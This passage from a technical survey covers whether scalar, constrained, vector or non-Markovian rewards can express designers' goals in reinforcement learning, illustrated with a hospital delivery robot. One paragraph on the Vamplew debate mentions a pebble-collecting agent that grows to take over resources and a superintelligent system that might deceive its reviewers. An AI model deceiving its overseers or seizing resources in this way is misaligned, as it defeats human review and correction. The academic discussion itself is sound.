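Another reply is that a designer who dislikes the parked robot never held Safety First. A designer who would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision for a full day of deliveries is willing to trade safety for deliveries at some rate. A scalar reward with a large enough penalty for collisions can then express the designer's preferences exactly. This seems right for most physical risks, including those in hospitals, where almost everything useful carries some danger. Shakerinava and colleagues say that ranked objectives suit only cases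 where no trade is acceptable, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

Ranked lists still have one practical advantage. A designer can rank safety first to ask for the lowest achievable risk without knowing in advance how low that is. A designer who instead sets a fixed limit on risk may pick one that no policy can meet.

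## A limit on one quantity while maximizing another: several rewards at once

A designer can set a limit on one quantity and have the agent maximize another within it, instead of giving one objective strict priority. Suppose the hospital robot repeats the same trip and drives either fast or slow each time. A fast trip has a reward of 1 and a noise level of 1 on the wards, and a slow trip has 0 for both. The hospital wants the highest average reward with an average noise level of at most 1/2.

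If the robot drives fast with probability p, its average reward and its average cost both equal p. The best value within the limit is p = 1/2, so the robot should toss a fair coin before each trip to decide whether to drive fast.

The usual way to combine the two numbers is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward, where λ is a fixed weight. But no value of λ makes the right policy the only optimal one. A fast trip is worth 1 − λ and a slow trip is worth 0. If λ is below 1, the robot always drives fast and breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, it always drives slow and earns no reward. If λ is exactly 1, every trip is worth 0, so the coin toss does no better than always driving fast or always driving slow.

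Choosing different rewards would not help. If a fast trip earns a, a slow trip earns b, and p is the probability of a fast trip, the average reward is pa + (1 − p)b. This is a straight line in p, so the average is either highest at p = 0 or p = 1, or the same for every p.

### Constrained MDPs

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximizes the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected totals of others within given limits. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) uses such tasks to question whether a single reward is enough for every problem. Many practical problems have this form, such as slowing the spread of a virus without stopping the economy, or making a self-driving car safe, efficient and comfortable.

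Constrained MDPs can require randomness, and the best action in a state can also depend on how often the agent starts there, which never happens in an ordinary MDP. In one of Szepesvári's examples, an agent starts in a left or a right state, and only the first step counts. On the left it can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward. On the right it can only stay, which earns 1 on both. The expected second reward must be at least 0. If the agent always starts on the left, it must always stay there. If it starts on the left three times in four, it should stay there with probability 2/3. If it starts there at most half the time, it should always move, because the second reward from starts on the right offsets the losses from moving.

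In the noise example, even the correct weight, λ = 1, does not determine how the robot should behave. With the limit included, the combined objective p − λ(p − 1/2) equals 1/2 for every p. This is the best average reward the limit allows, but since every p gives the same value, maximizing the objective does not single one out. Szepesvári compares this to playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who picks at random. Every strategy wins equally often on average, but only picking at random yourself is safe if the opponent can adapt.

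If a website chooses at random what each customer sees, its owners will find it harder to explain or reproduce its decisions. But when random choices are allowed, finding the best policy is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. Without them, even checking whether any policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large problem. Szepesvári proves this with a map of N towns. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves home, and the limits force its discounted total to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ). A policy without randomness can achieve this only by returning home after exactly N steps, which requires a round trip that visits every town once, and deciding whether such a trip exists is known to be NP-hard.

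### Whether a constrained goal is a goal

Bowling and colleagues argue that constrained tasks do not always fit their definition of a goal, because they can violate independence and continuity. Their example has four histories, in which an agent goes left (L) or right (R) twice. The agent maximizes the expected base reward, and the expected secondary reward must be at least 0. As published, the example is inconsistent, because the argument about independence needs RR to be within the limit and the argument about continuity needs it to be outside. The following numbers support both arguments:

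| History | Base reward | Secondary reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 10 | −1 |
| RL | 4 | 0 |
| LR | 1 | 0 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The designer prefers anything within the limit to anything outside it, so RL is better than LL. Mixing each of them equally with RR gives an expected base reward of 2 for the mixture with RL and 5 for the mixture with LL. Both mixtures are within the limit, since their expected secondary rewards are 1/2 and 0, respectively. The designer therefore prefers the mixture with LL, which reverses the original preference and violates independence.

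The designer ranks RL above LR and LR above LL, so the continuity axiom requires some mixture of RL and LL to be exactly as good as LR. No such mixture exists. Any chance of LL pushes the expected secondary reward below 0, which makes the mixture worse than LR. Without that chance, the mixture is just RL, which is better than LR.

Requiring goals to satisfy the axioms would rule out constrained goals as counterexamples to the reward hypothesis, but it would also narrow the hypothesis to a theorem about preferences that satisfy certain conditions. Sutton's original claim was broader. It was about everything we mean by goals and purposes, and a hospital that limits average noise has a purpose in the ordinary sense.

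A stronger defense would show that something is wrong with constrained goals, and the failure of independence provides an argument for this. Suppose a fair coin decides whether RR happens or the designer gets to choose between LL and RL. Before the toss, the designer plans to choose LL, because the plan as a whole is within the limit. If the coin then gives the designer the choice, RR can no longer happen and LL alone breaks the limit, so the designer switches to RL, abandoning the best plan even though nothing unexpected happened.

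How serious this is depends on the purpose of the limit. If the hospital chose 1/2 because it did not know how to weigh noise against speed, a scalar reward with the right weight would express that trade-off better than the limit does. But some limits are meant to apply to averages. When a regulator limits the average emissions of a carmaker's fleet, it makes sense for the carmaker to consider its other models when deciding about one.

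The violations also arise because the limit applies to an expected total. If the hospital instead allowed at most five fast trips in any day of ten trips, each day would either stay within the limit or exceed it, and a utility function could assign a very low value to every day that exceeds it. Such preferences can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, though the reward for a trip must depend on how many fast trips the robot has already made that day.

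### A weight that moves

Many algorithms for constrained tasks, called Lagrangian methods, put a weight λ on the cost and keep adjusting it. They raise λ when the cost is above the limit and lower it, but never below 0, when the cost is below the limit.

In the noise example, suppose λ starts at 0 and after each trip we add 0.6 times the difference between that trip's cost and 1/2. The robot always makes the best trip for the current weight. It drives fast four times, while λ rises from 0 to 1.2. Then it drives slow once, λ falls to 0.9, and from then on fast and slow trips alternate. The robot has driven fast 52 times after 100 trips and 502 times after 1,000, so its average cost approaches 1/2. The best policy for the current weight is always to drive fast forever or slow forever, and neither solves the task, but the average over time does.

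*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) extended this method to a much larger class of goals. An agent's occupancy d(s, a) is the share of its time it spends taking action a in state s. An ordinary expected reward is a weighted sum of these shares, Σ r(s, a)d(s, a). In a convex MDP, the agent minimizes a convex function f(d). A function is convex if its value at a weighted average of two occupancies is never more than the same weighted average of its values at each. Examples of such goals include staying close to an expert's occupancy, visiting all states as evenly as possible, and keeping given quantities within limits.

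Zahavy and colleagues prove that, for some of these goals, no fixed reward has the same best policies as the goal itself. Any fixed reward can be maximized by a policy that doesn't use randomness, but an agent that must spread its time evenly may need to choose actions at random.

The problem can be treated as a game between two players. One sets the rewards, and the other, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, maximizes them. In the simplest version, the reward for each state and action is minus the slope of f at the agent's average occupancy so far. Suppose an agent should divide its time evenly between two rooms, and f is the sum of d ln d over the rooms, where d is the fraction of time spent in each. If the agent has spent 75% of its time in the first room and 25% in the second, the rewards are −0.71 and 0.39. The agent therefore goes to the second room, whose reward falls as its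 share of the time grows. With suitable algorithms for both players, the shortfall from the best possible value shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

The paper's title is therefore true only in a limited sense. The moving reward lets designers use standard learning algorithms for goals that no fixed reward can express. But the function f defines the goal, and a separate process has to track the agent's past behavior and keep updating the reward.

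A convex goal also ignores some differences between histories. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) notes that such goals can rank policies but not individual trajectories, because they depend only on average occupancy. Suppose a robot tosses a coin once, on its first day, and then drives fast forever or slow forever. Its expected occupancy is the same as if it tossed a coin before every trip, so a convex goal treats the two policies as equally good. But half of the robots that toss only once would break the noise limit every day.

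### The last policy and the average policy

Because the weight keeps moving, training may stop at one of the extreme policies. In a small environment, the designer can calculate the average occupancy and derive a policy from it, which gives the coin toss in the noise example. But Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) point out in *ReLOAD* that averaging the parameters of neural networks does not work as a substitute.

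In one experiment, a simulated walker was trained to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. The belief that the best fixed weighting of the rewards would solve such tasks has been called the "scalarization fallacy". A fixed reward does come close when the limit is so extreme that one of the rewards dominates.

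Their method replaces the current gradient in each learning step with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which damps the swings. Both the policy and the weight need this change, since changing only one can leave the cycling in place. They prove that the last policy, not only the average, then converges to a solution, and their experiments with small MDPs and neural networks show the same improvement.

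Szepesvári considers how quickly the policy and the weight should each change during learning. In a simulation with one state and two actions, much like the noise example, only the one that changed more slowly settled at its best value, so the policy should change slowly and the weight quickly. Almost all the two-speed papers Szepesvári had seen did the reverse. Szepesvári knew of no complete analysis of the recommended version, which oscillated and converged slowly even in this tiny example.

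### A weight the agent can see

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) keeps changing the weight forever but includes it in the state the agent observes. In its main example, an agent patrols a base and two sites. From the base it can go to either site, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing each available action with equal probability is optimal, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. But maximizing a weighted sum of rewards sends the agent to one extreme or another, except when both sites have a weight of exactly 1 and every policy is equally good.

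During training, the agent learns what to do for every combination of place and weights. After training, the update rule keeps adjusting the weights, and the agent switches behavior as they change. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the weights as a form of memory, since each one records how far the agent has fallen behind a requirement. In the noise example, λ is always 0.6 times the number of fast trips beyond half the total.

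Their theorem assumes that some policy stays strictly within every limit. It guarantees, with probability 1, that the long-run averages in a single run satisfy the limits. This is stronger than a guarantee about the average over many runs, and it rules out the robot that tosses only one coin. The average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best possible, where η is the step size of the weight updates and B is the largest gap between a single step's reward or cost and its limit. For the noise example this bound is 0.6 × 0.25/2 = 0.075, although the alternating robot loses nothing in the long run.

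In a larger test, an agent moved around a square with four regions and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them. All 100 runs met the requirements.

State augmentation restores a Markov reward, because the weighted reward depends only on the present action and the enlarged state, but it does not reduce the task to maximizing that reward. During training the agent treats the weights as fixed, so it does not plan for how its actions will change them. The limits hold because the update rule keeps adjusting the weights; if λ were frozen at 0.9, the robot would always drive fast.

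### The dispute over whether reward is enough

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) started a broader debate with *Reward is enough*, which argued that the pursuit of reward can explain intelligence and all its associated abilities. Their hypothesis is about which abilities an agent will develop by maximizing reward, whereas the reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent needs a vector reward, with several numbers at each step instead of one.

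Silver and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose the hospital robot has three possible daily routines:

| Routine | Medicines delivered | Meals delivered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
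| C | 0 | 10 |

Each routine is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other routine is at least as good on both counts and better on one. But no weighted sum favors B. If medicines have weight w and meals 1 − w, A scores 10w, B scores 4 and C scores 10(1 − w), so either A or C always scores at least 5.

This objection is sound against weighted sums but weaker against scalar rewards in general. If the hospital cares about expected totals, the robot can toss a coin each morning to choose between A and C. It then delivers five of each on average, which is better than B on both counts. When such random choices are allowed, every Pareto-optimal combination of expected totals has the highest score for some weights, although it may tie with others.

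B is still the best routine if the hospital needs medicines and meals on the same day. If a day's value is the smaller of the two numbers, B is worth 4 every day and the coin toss is worth 0. But this value is a single number, and maximizing its expectation satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A scalar reward can therefore represent this goal, as long as it can depend on the deliveries so far that day. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case with strict priorities, which violate the continuity axiom.

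Each side also claims that its approach is more general. Silver and colleagues regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case of a vector with one entry. This is correct, but the agent also needs a rule for comparing vectors to choose what to do. If that rule satisfies the four axioms, a single utility can replace it.

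A more practical argument for separate rewards is that goals can change. An agent that sees separate rewards for speed, energy and safety can learn about all three at once and adapt quickly if their importance changes, whereas an agent that sees only the total must learn again. This is an advantage, but an agent maximizing a scalar reward could also receive the separate numbers as ordinary observations.

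Vamplew and colleagues agree that a scalar reward can account for some of the abilities on Silver and colleagues' list, namely learning, imitation, and the emergence of a basic language. They think that other abilities involve several objectives. Perception, for instance, requires weighing the effort of gathering information against the consequences of a mistake, and sophisticated speech may involve persuading someone without losing their trust. These are real trade-offs, but a single reward can include them, even when they are nonlinear. Vamplew and colleagues add that games with vector payoffs may have no Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. This shows that vector and scalar problems differ, but it hardly makes vectors a more convenient basis for social intelligence.

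The biological evidence can also be interpreted in more than one way. Animals have separate drives for food, water, warmth and company, and food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. Vamplew and colleagues argue that no chemical signal or brain region represents one overall reward. Dopamine, for example, seems to signal that something was better than expected rather than how good it was. But a scalar reward can also make food worth more to a hungry agent, if the state includes hunger. Vamplew and colleagues grant that evolution optimizes a single quantity, reproductive success, and has produced creatures with many drives, and that an artificial agent might develop internal rewards in the same way. They think it is more practical to design those rewards explicitly.

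The last argument from Vamplew and colleagues concerns safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects, and eventually learns about tides, invents tools and founds a company to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. They prefer an agent with separate objectives that can explain its trade-offs, refer unfamiliar ones to a person, and accept new priorities after a review, though they acknowledge that a superintelligent system might deceive its reviewers. These abilities are good reasons to keep objectives separate during design and oversight. But separate objectives do not protect anything the designer forgot to include, and a pebble collector with a second reward for saving energy could still do great harm.

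Vamplew and colleagues make a good case that some goals need more than a weighted sum of rewards and that separate rewards help designers. They do not refute the claim that intelligence could develop from a scalar reward, because an agent might acquire general abilities while pursuing a goal that a scalar can express.

### Which goals several rewards can express

Two mathematical results make the comparison between scalar and vector rewards more exact. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) considers a designer who divides a list of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The designer wants a vector reward, with a minimum for each entry, such that every acceptable policy meets all the minimums and every unacceptable policy misses at least one.

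In Miura's main example, an agent has two states and two actions, and it should take a different action in each state. If it alternates between the states with a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted number of steps is 10. The discounted number of uses of action 2 is about 5.3 or 4.7 if the agent takes it in only one state, depending on which state, and 0 or 10 if the agent always takes the same action. Requiring this number to be between 2 and 8 separates the acceptable policies from the others. No scalar Markov reward can make all the acceptable policies optimal and no others, because both actions would have to be optimal in both states, which would make always taking the same action optimal too.

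Miura proves that a suitable vector reward exists if and only if there is no unacceptable policy whose occupancy is a mixture of the acceptable policies' occupancies. In the noise example, two limits can separate the coin toss from the two extremes by requiring the robot to drive fast at least half the time and at most half the time. No number of rewards and minimums can express the opposite demand, that the robot drive always fast or always slow but never mix the two. The coin toss lies exactly between the two acceptable policies, so it meets every minimum that they both meet.

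If every policy is deterministic, a vector reward always works, provided that no acceptable policy has the same occupancy as an unacceptable one. The vector never needs more entries than there are unacceptable policies, but that number can be enormous, since two actions and 20 states already allow more than a million deterministic policies. The result also covers only the limits of a constrained MDP, because the agent has nothing to maximize.

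Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a single reward can replace several. They require the new reward to work with the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor, and to rank all policies, not just the best ones, in the same order as the original goal. They also assume that the original goal ranks policies only by their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ on the separate rewards. Under these conditions, they prove that if any scalar Markov reward works, then so does a weighted sum,

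R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a).

The proof relies on expected returns being linear functions of occupancy. If two policies have the same return on every separate reward, they rank equally under the goal, so they must also have equal returns under the new reward. A linear function that never changes while k other linear functions stay the same must be a weighted sum of those functions plus a constant. One lemma in the proof needs a small repair because it implies that the set of achievable occupancies has no boundary, but in the noise example always driving fast is on the boundary. The argument still works if it starts from a policy in the interior, such as the coin toss.

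The theorem is close to one the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. He showed that if a group's utility depends only on its members' expected utilities, it must be a weighted sum of them.

Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that a single numerical reward cannot represent strict priorities, maximizing the lowest of several returns, or limits, except in special cases such as a limit that every policy meets. They rank policies that break a limit by how far they break it. In the noise example, a policy's rank therefore rises with p up to 1/2 and then falls, and no straight line can reproduce that pattern.

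Goals that depend only on the expected returns of several rewards may require a randomized policy, but they don't require memory. Szepesvári's post includes a proof that, for any policy with memory, some policy without memory has the same occupancy and therefore the same expected returns. Skalse and Abate explain the result intuitively by suggesting that some goals with several rewards require the agent to remember how much of each reward it has collected, which is not quite right for goals that depend only on expected returns.

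The theorem's conditions do not cover every case. A designer who cares only about the best policy can often use a scalar reward, if that policy involves no randomness. The theorem also does not cover state augmentation, which changes the set of states, or rewards with different discount factors. Nor does it cover goals such as "the smaller of today's two totals", which depend on what actually happens rather than on expected returns. Skalse and Abate defend their strict standard by arguing, as Pitis does, that agents in complex environments often cannot find the best policy.

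### Several rewards in the training of language models

Developers of large language models also want several things at once, such as correct answers and readable explanations, and a simple way to combine them is to add their rewards in fixed proportions. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek did this for its reasoning model R1, according to its 2025 report. An earlier version was rewarded for correct answers and the right format, but it often mixed languages in its reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek calculated the share of words in the intended language and added it directly to the accuracy reward. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance.

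If a correct answer earns 1, this sum values a ten-point increase in the percentage of words in the intended language the same as a ten-point increase in the chance of a correct answer. The developers could instead set a limit, requiring an average of, say, 95% of words in the intended language, and use a moving weight to enforce it. Training would then not reward sacrificing accuracy for consistency beyond 95%.

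## Tasks that depend on the past: memory, risk and keeping options open

A Markov reward is assigned to each step separately, so it cannot depend on how an agent's actions at different steps combine. Suppose a hospital robot serves lunch on the east ward and dinner on the west ward every day, with either soup or salad at each meal. The kitchen staff want it to serve one of each per day and do not mind which ward gets which. If the robot has no record at dinner of what it served at lunch, it has four deterministic policies. Two are good (soup then salad, and salad then soup) and two are bad (soup twice, and salad twice).

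No Markov reward makes both good policies better than both bad ones. The robot's choice of dish does not affect where it goes next, so the discounted numbers of visits to the two wards, d_E and d_W, are the same for every policy. A policy that serves x on the east ward and y on the west ward therefore has the value

V(x, y) = d_E r(E, x) + d_W r(W, y).

It follows that

V(soup, salad) + V(salad, soup) = V(soup, soup) + V(salad, salad),

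because each side contains each of the four rewards once, with the same weights. If both good policies beat both bad ones, the left side would be larger.

The result also holds if the robot's actions affect where it goes. In an MDP, a policy that is not optimal can be changed in some single state to produce a policy at least as good. If one good policy is worse than the other, it must allow such a change, but changing a good policy's action in any one state produces a bad policy. If both good policies are optimal, the bad ones are too, as in the task that Miura expressed with two limits on a second reward.

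### Which sets of policies a reward can pick out

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) present the two-state task in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider three ways to specify a task. A designer can give a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of some fixed length. The rankings may leave some pairs unranked. They prove that each kind includes tasks with no suitable Markov reward, and the two-state task is an example for all three.

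A reward can fit a set of acceptable policies in a strict or a loose sense. The strict sense requires all the acceptable policies to be optimal and all others to be worse. The loose sense only requires every acceptable policy to beat every unacceptable one. Suppose the kitchen accepts anything except salad twice. A reward of 1 for soup and 0 for salad works in the loose sense. No reward works in the strict sense, because the three acceptable policies would need equal values, and by the equation above the fourth policy would then have that value too.

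If every policy visits every state, a goal passes the test for the strict sense when the acceptable policies are exactly those that choose from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for others then works. No reward works for any other set of policies, because any combination of optimal actions is itself an optimal policy. The kitchen's rule fails this test because the allowed dinner depends on the lunch. Another example from Abel and colleagues also fails. In it, an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes the same way.

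They also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, it lists their neighbors, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It calculates the discounted occupancy of every acceptable policy and neighbor, which lets it write each policy's value as a linear function of the unknown rewards. It then solves a linear program for rewards that give the acceptable policies equal values and put every neighbor at least ε lower, with ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is zero, no reward works. In the kitchen example, each of the two bad policies must be at least ε below the good ones, so the equation above gives 2ε ≤ 0.

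Checking the neighbors is enough because any unacceptable policy can be turned into an optimal one through single changes that never lower its value. This sequence must include a neighbor, so the original policy cannot be better than that neighbor. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the task, although a task that lists policies one by one can be very long. If the reward can take only finitely many values, a version of the problem is NP-hard.

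In their first experiment, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, usually with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell most noticeably as the policies in a set became less alike. The test above explains why. With four states and three actions, each policy has 80 alternatives, and only 8 of them differ from it in a single state. Two random policies therefore have a 10% chance of forming a set with a suitable reward. The experiment shows that such failures are common among random tasks, but not how common they are among the tasks people choose.

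The second experiment used a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways at each step. The two acceptable policies were very cautious, moving in a safe direction when next to the fire and relying on slipping to make progress. Q-learning quickly found one of these policies when trained with the algorithm's reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behavior. The algorithm's reward offers little practical advantage, since the designer had to know the acceptable policies before calculating it.

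The algorithm can also combine the constraints from several environments to look for one reward that works in all of them. Such a reward may not exist, even if each environment has a suitable reward of its own.

### Preferences about things that never happen

Abel and colleagues give another counterexample, in which the agent can stay in the first state forever. The only acceptable policy stays there, and would take action 1 in the second state if it ever got there. A policy that also stays but would take action 2 in the second state is unacceptable. No reward can rank the first policy above the second, because neither ever visits the second state.

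Bowling and colleagues trace the two counterexamples to different causes. In this one, the two policies produce identical histories, so a designer who prefers one of them is not ranking policies by their histories. That breaks one of the assumptions Bowling and colleagues use to connect goals to policies, rather than one of the five axioms. The problem is easy to fix if the designer can occasionally start the agent in the second state, because its action there would then matter.

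The kitchen's rule breaks the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Salad is the better dinner after soup at lunch, and soup is better after salad. Under the axiom, an earlier step can shrink the difference in value between two dinners but never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues mention only one of the two comparisons in their explanation, but the argument needs both.

### When the best choice depends on earlier luck

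Attitudes to risk can also make the past matter. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. It faces the same state at the second step whatever happened at the first. The designer scores policies by the mean of the total minus λ times its variance. If the two random rewards are equally likely, the deterministic options are these:

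| Second reward | Possible totals | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Same as the first | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25λ and choosing the opposite scores 1, so choosing the opposite is best when λ is above 2. Choosing at random does not help, because the score is convex in the probabilities and so is highest at a deterministic option. Choosing the opposite requires memory, but any Markov reward has a memoryless optimal policy. So no Markov reward on these states has the right policy as its only optimum.

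Bowling and colleagues again attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the missing information to the state. This produces the right choice here, but a variance penalty also violates independence, which adding memory cannot fix. The designer prefers 1 for certain to 0 for certain. If each is mixed equally with a further outcome of 0, the first mixture scores 0.5 − 0.25λ and the second scores 0. When λ is above 2, the first score is negative, so the designer would turn down a free coin toss that wins either 1 or nothing.

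The penalty can also make an agent abandon its original plan. The best plan at the start is to choose 0 next if the first reward is 1. But no randomness remains after that reward, so an agent that recalculated the score from that point would choose 1.

Economists more often represent caution with a concave utility function, such as the logarithm of wealth, in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers $900,000 for certain to an even chance of $2,000,000 or nothing. This preference fits the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a utility function over whole histories can represent it. Skalse and Abate ask whether a Markov reward can also represent it.

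Their theorem covers two Markov rewards that share a discount factor of at least 0.5. If the two returns rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A designer therefore cannot make an agent more cautious by finding a Markov reward whose return is the logarithm of the original return, or an exponential or quadratic function of it.

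Skalse and Abate were unsure whether the theorem needs a lower limit on the discount factor, and a small example shows that it does. Suppose an agent has one state and three actions with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.1. Later steps can change the return by at most about 0.11 in total, so the first step where two sequences differ decides which is better. Changing the middle reward to 0.4 keeps the order of all sequences, but the new return is not a multiple of the old one plus a constant. This exception matters little in practice because designers usually choose discount factors of 0.9 or more.

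The theorem also assumes that any sequence of states and actions might occur. In an environment shaped like a tree, the agent can reach each state by only one route, so the state already records the past. Skalse and Abate note that a Markov reward can then express any transformation of the return.

### Objectives with different discount factors

Memory can be necessary even when each objective has an ordinary Markov reward and the designer simply adds them up. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, imagines an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Some plans then have these values today:

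| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. From today's point of view, play is worth 0.5 today and 0.25 tomorrow, while work is worth 0.3 today and 0.27 tomorrow. Each day of delay multiplies the weight of work relative to play by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. But an agent that recalculates each day will reach the same plan every time, so it will play forever, which has the lowest value in the table.

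Pitis proves that this conflict is general. Suppose the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, which rules out changes of plan like this one. Suppose also that two plans are equally good overall if they are equally good on every objective. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is then a weighted sum, V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, apart from a constant. Writing a prime for the value of what follows the first step, each objective satisfies Vᵢ = Rᵢ + γᵢVᵢ′, so

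V = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + γ₁w₁V₁′ + γ₂w₂V₂′.

But if the combined preferences have a Markov reward R and a discount factor γ of their own, it must also be true that

V = R + γw₁V₁′ + γw₂V₂′.

The two equations can agree for every possible future only if γ₁ = γ = γ₂. If the discount factors differ, at least one of the requirements must be dropped.

Pitis lets the reward depend on more than the present state and action. The agent keeps one extra number for each objective, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by γᵢ/γ after each step. The theorem does not determine γ, but if it is 0.9, the number for work stays at 1 and the number for play falls to 5/9 after one day. Play is then worth 0.5 × 5/9, or about 0.28, on the second day, so the agent works. In this example, a count of the days would work equally well because the discount factors never change.

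This solves the agent's planning problem by applying the first day's preferences to every later day, but it isn't obvious that they should apply. If the days were generations of people, few would want the first generation to decide everything. Pitis therefore proposes partly resetting the weights at each step, as a compromise. A number η sets how much of the old weights to keep, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

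Pitis tests this on a version of the example in which the agent's preference gradually shifts over ten days, from playing now to playing once every ten days. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which has a value of 3.2 under its first-day preferences. With η = 0, it plays for five days before changing to every tenth day, and the value falls to 2.635. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This plan has a value of 3.105, only about 3% below the maximum, and satisfies much of what the agent prefers on later days.

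### Reward machines

The usual remedy in all these cases is to add the relevant part of the past to the state. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. If the state leaves out earlier requests, the robot may learn to make coffee all the time or never, depending on how often people ask. Adding one variable that records whether a request is outstanding makes the reward Markov.

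A reward machine is a systematic way to add such variables. It has a finite number of internal states, and rules that specify how each event changes the internal state and what reward it earns. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, use the example of a robot that has to visit office E, then office F, then its starting point A. It earns 1, 2 and 10 for these visits if it makes them in the right order. The machine needs four internal states, numbered by how many of the visits the robot has completed. If the robot wanders through F, E, A, F and A, the machine works as follows:

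| Place reached | State before | Reward | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 10 | 3 |

The robot earns 0 on its first visit to A and 10 on its second, so the reward depends on both the robot's position and the machine's internal state. The robot's next position depends only on its present position and action, and the machine's next state depends only on its present state and the robot's new position. Treating the position and internal state together as the state therefore gives an ordinary MDP with a Markov reward, and standard Q-learning converges to the best policy under its usual conditions.

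The memory is also small. The office has 165 positions and the machine has four internal states, so there are 660 pairs of position and state. By comparison, if the robot can move in four directions, ten moves can produce more than a million different histories. The machine can also speed up learning, because the agent can use it to calculate what a move would have earned in each internal state and update its estimates for all four after a single move.

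The kitchen's robot needs only a machine that records which dish the robot served at lunch and rewards it for serving the other one at dinner. This is consistent with Abel and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the designer uses the original states.

Most reward machines need someone to write a program that recognizes events such as "the robot is in office E". Krug and Neider use conditions on the raw state instead, such as a range of coordinates. Their learning algorithm can also discover the machine. It starts with a machine that has a single internal state. Whenever the machine predicts the wrong reward, the algorithm adds the episode to a list of counterexamples and looks for a machine that fits them all. In their tests, the new methods did better than standard reinforcement learning and as well as existing reward machine methods.

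Noise makes such learning much harder. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, consider a miner who must pick up equipment, find gold or platinum, and carry it to a market where prices fluctuate. An ordinary reward machine attaches one exact reward to each change of state. Either no machine of this kind fits the sale prices, or the algorithm adds more and more internal states to account for random differences in price. A stochastic reward machine instead attaches a probability distribution over rewards to each change of state.

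Corazza and colleagues prove that two stochastic machines have the same optimal policy if their rewards always have the same expected values. This simplifies learning, because the algorithm only has to find the right averages. It still needs to know how large the noise can be, and the noise must not hide the difference between two kinds of reward. The result assumes that the agent maximizes the expected sum of rewards. If the designer penalizes variance, two machines with the same averages can have different optimal policies.

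### Remembering a running total

A reward machine with finitely many states cannot keep an unlimited count. If a robot must collect as many empty trays as it handed out, a machine with ten states will eventually use the same state for two different numbers of trays. Goals that depend on such a count need memory that can store a number.

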